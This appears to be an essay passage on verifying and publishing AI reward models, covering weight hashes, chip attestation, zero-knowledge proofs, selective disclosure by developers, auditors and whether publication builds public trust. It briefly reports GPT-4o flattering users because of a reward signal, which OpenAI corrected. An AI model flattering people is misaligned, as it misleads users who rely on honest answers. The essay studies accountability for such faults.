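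A developer could instead ask a third party to vouch for the match. An auditor on the premises could calculate the stored reward model's fingerprint and compare it with the training records. Some chips can also sign a statement about which program and files they ran, which is called attestation. Xia and colleagues note that this is fast but requires trust in the chip's maker. Cloud companies already use attestation for security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between this and a version that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips, which an AI company that runs its own data centre also has.

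Zero-knowledge proofs would require the least trust in any person or company. They let a developer prove that it carried out a stated calculation on committed data without revealing the data. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) built such proofs for the scores of reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to generate and 2 to 5 seconds to check. The proved scores agreed with the original model on 93.5% to 99% of comparisons, rather than all of them, because the method has to round the model's calculations.

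Such proofs would strengthen query access, because a developer could no longer commit to one reward model and secretly answer queries with another. Proving the scores of all 128,000 tokens in a vocabulary one at a time would take at least 74 days on the prototype. Researchers could instead collect all the scores first and then request proofs for a random hundred, which would take about an hour and a half at the fastest reported speed. But Liao and colleagues don't claim to prove that a reward model is well trained or unbiased, and their proofs cover the scores it returns to users, not its earlier use in training an assistant.

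Proving the training itself is much harder. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes researchers as only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a day of training would need nearly three years of proving, unless many machines shared the work. For reinforcement learning, a lab would also have to prove how the assistant generated each answer and how the reward model scored it.

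Xia and colleagues also describe a kind of proof that takes less computation, which shows that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation it needs doesn't depend on the length of the training. A developer might adapt this to prove that its assistant's answers score highly on the published reward model, but an assistant trained on a similar reward model could score highly too.

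| Method | What outsiders still have to trust | State in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That the developer trained the assistant with that file | Ready to use |
| Signed training log with repeated updates | The program that signs the log | Tested on models with up to 2 billion weights |
| Auditor on the premises | The auditor and the company's records | Possible now, if the company allows it |
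| Attestation by secure chips | The chip's maker and its defences against tampering | In commercial use for cloud security, but not yet strong enough for governance |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | That the committed model also trained the assistant | Prototypes with up to 8 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | What the developer says about where the data came from | Early prototypes, far too slow for a leading assistant |

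The most practical option today combines the first and third methods. The developer publishes a fingerprint before training, and an auditor later compares it with the records.

### What a developer can leave out

A developer could prove that a reward model is genuine and still mislead people by publishing selectively. For example, releasing only GPT-4o's primary grader might have misled people.

Who chooses what a developer publishes can matter more than how much it publishes. Suppose a developer uses ten graders, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that one of them has a serious fault. They examine nine and find nothing wrong. If they picked the nine at random, the chance of a fault drops to 9%. If the developer picked them and would have held back a faulty one, the chance is still 50%. Even if outsiders examined only five graders picked at random and found nothing wrong, the chance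 would drop to 33%.

This calculation assumes that outsiders would recognise the fault if they saw it, and that they have a complete list of graders to choose from. The second assumption is harder to meet, but a log like Liu and Sharma's could help, because undeclared training would break the chain. They say someone with only the log and the finished model's weights could detect that the developer had trained on undeclared data, without learning what the data was. But the log begins with a declared starting model, so it doesn't cover whatever shaped that model.

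A log can't show where the human judgements came from either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verifying training means little without credible claims about the data. A developer could prove that it trained a reward model on exactly 100,000 comparisons and still lie about who made them. To check, outsiders would need evidence such as contracts, payment records or interviews with annotators.

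Publishing too much can also hide things. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing everything on hundreds of reams of paper. A developer with many graders could similarly release every version of each without listing which ones mattered, leaving outsiders to search for them.

### Finding competent examiners and a forum

Publishing a reward model doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. None of the outside tests described earlier covered NVIDIA's large generative reward models, which need expensive chips to run. When auditors do examine a system, the company can manipulate the evidence, according to research cited by Goyal and colleagues, so auditors have to test the evidence as well as the system.

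Good findings may then have no effect, because researchers usually publish them as papers, which developers don't have to answer. Publishing is also slow, so a developer may have replaced the assistant by the time a paper appears.

A regulator could be the forum in Bovens's sense, but current laws give regulators little reason to ask about ordinary values. According to Goyal and colleagues, even the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

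### Do developers pay for what outsiders find?

Meeting the last condition requires cases where outsiders reported a fault in a reward model or preference dataset and the developer changed its conduct as a result. OpenAI's two best-documented corrections, of GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins, are not such cases. In both, the problem appeared in the finished assistant's behaviour, and OpenAI's own staff linked it to a reward signal that outsiders could not test.

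Neither episode therefore supports the idea that outside inspection of reward models changes what developers do. Inspection may still have had effects that outsiders can't see, because a developer can read a paper and fix the fault in its next version without telling anyone. In Bovens's view, the possibility of consequences, rather than actual punishment, separates accountability from simply providing information. A developer that expected outsiders to inspect a reward model might fix the model's faults before release, which would leave no public case to find.

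*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides accountability into three steps: an actor explains its conduct, a forum questions and judges it, and consequences follow. OpenAI voluntarily completed much of the first step in its posts about GPT-4o. Readers could criticise the posts, but had no power to make OpenAI reveal the weights of its reward signals.

### Does publication remove trust or move it?

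Every method in the table leaves something to be taken on trust, so a sceptic can argue that publication only moves trust from the developer to auditors, chip makers and programmers. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a reward model favours one political party relies on the journalist, the researchers and whoever chose the test statements. O'Neill's argument that every safeguard ultimately rests on trust applies here.

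It matters whom people have to trust, and how many of them would have to fail at once for a fault to go unnoticed. A private audit protects the public only if the auditor is competent and honest. When a reward model is public, one good examiner among many can be enough to expose a fault, because others can repeat the test to check the result. Independent researchers can also build a reputation by finding a fault, while the developer may have a reason to hide it.

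Deceit is also riskier when others can check a company's claims. If a company would lose more than 20 times as much from getting caught as it gains from a lie, even a 5% chance of getting caught makes the lie a net loss on average. Publication could therefore discourage deceit even if outsiders examined only a few reward models and missed many faults. However, even certain detection won't deter a company that loses nothing when outsiders expose a lie.

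O'Neill's own standard supports this kind of disclosure. OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets" gives readers almost nothing to test. A published reward model with a version number, a date and a fingerprint is a specific claim from a known source that researchers can test. Publication can therefore give people better reasons to trust a developer or not, though it can't replace trust.

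### Does publication help the public or only specialists?

Few people could examine a reward model themselves. In her 2009 address, O'Neill said accountability has two purposes: to give institutions a reason to behave well and to help the public decide whom to trust. She warned that evidence useful for the first may be useless for the second. For example, patients sign consent forms they can't understand, which may protect the doctor from liability without giving the patient a reason for trust.

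If a developer published only a reward model's weights, specialists could use them to put pressure on the developer, and the public would benefit indirectly if it then trained a better assistant. But most people would be no better able to judge the developer's claims. Annotator instructions and rubrics would be more useful to them.

Simple scores don't solve this problem. O'Neill criticises school league tables that count exam passes as though every subject were equally hard, which makes the tables easy to read but less trustworthy. A reward model's overall score on a leaderboard similarly combines safety, mathematics and conversation into one number, which can hide a bias against a group of people.

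The specialists need not all be machine learning researchers. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that transparency makes it easier to bring "new and unexpectedly useful people" into the conversation. Speakers of African American Language know better than most engineers whether a translated question still means the same thing, and a nurse may notice that a reward model prefers a confident answer to a safe one. They would need a simple interface and some technical help.

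Other people could use the findings if researchers reported them in a form that is easy to check. A useful report would name the version tested, show two answers that differ only in the suspected feature, give both scores, and state who ran and paid for the test. Readers who couldn't run the model could then see whether other groups had repeated the test and got the same result.
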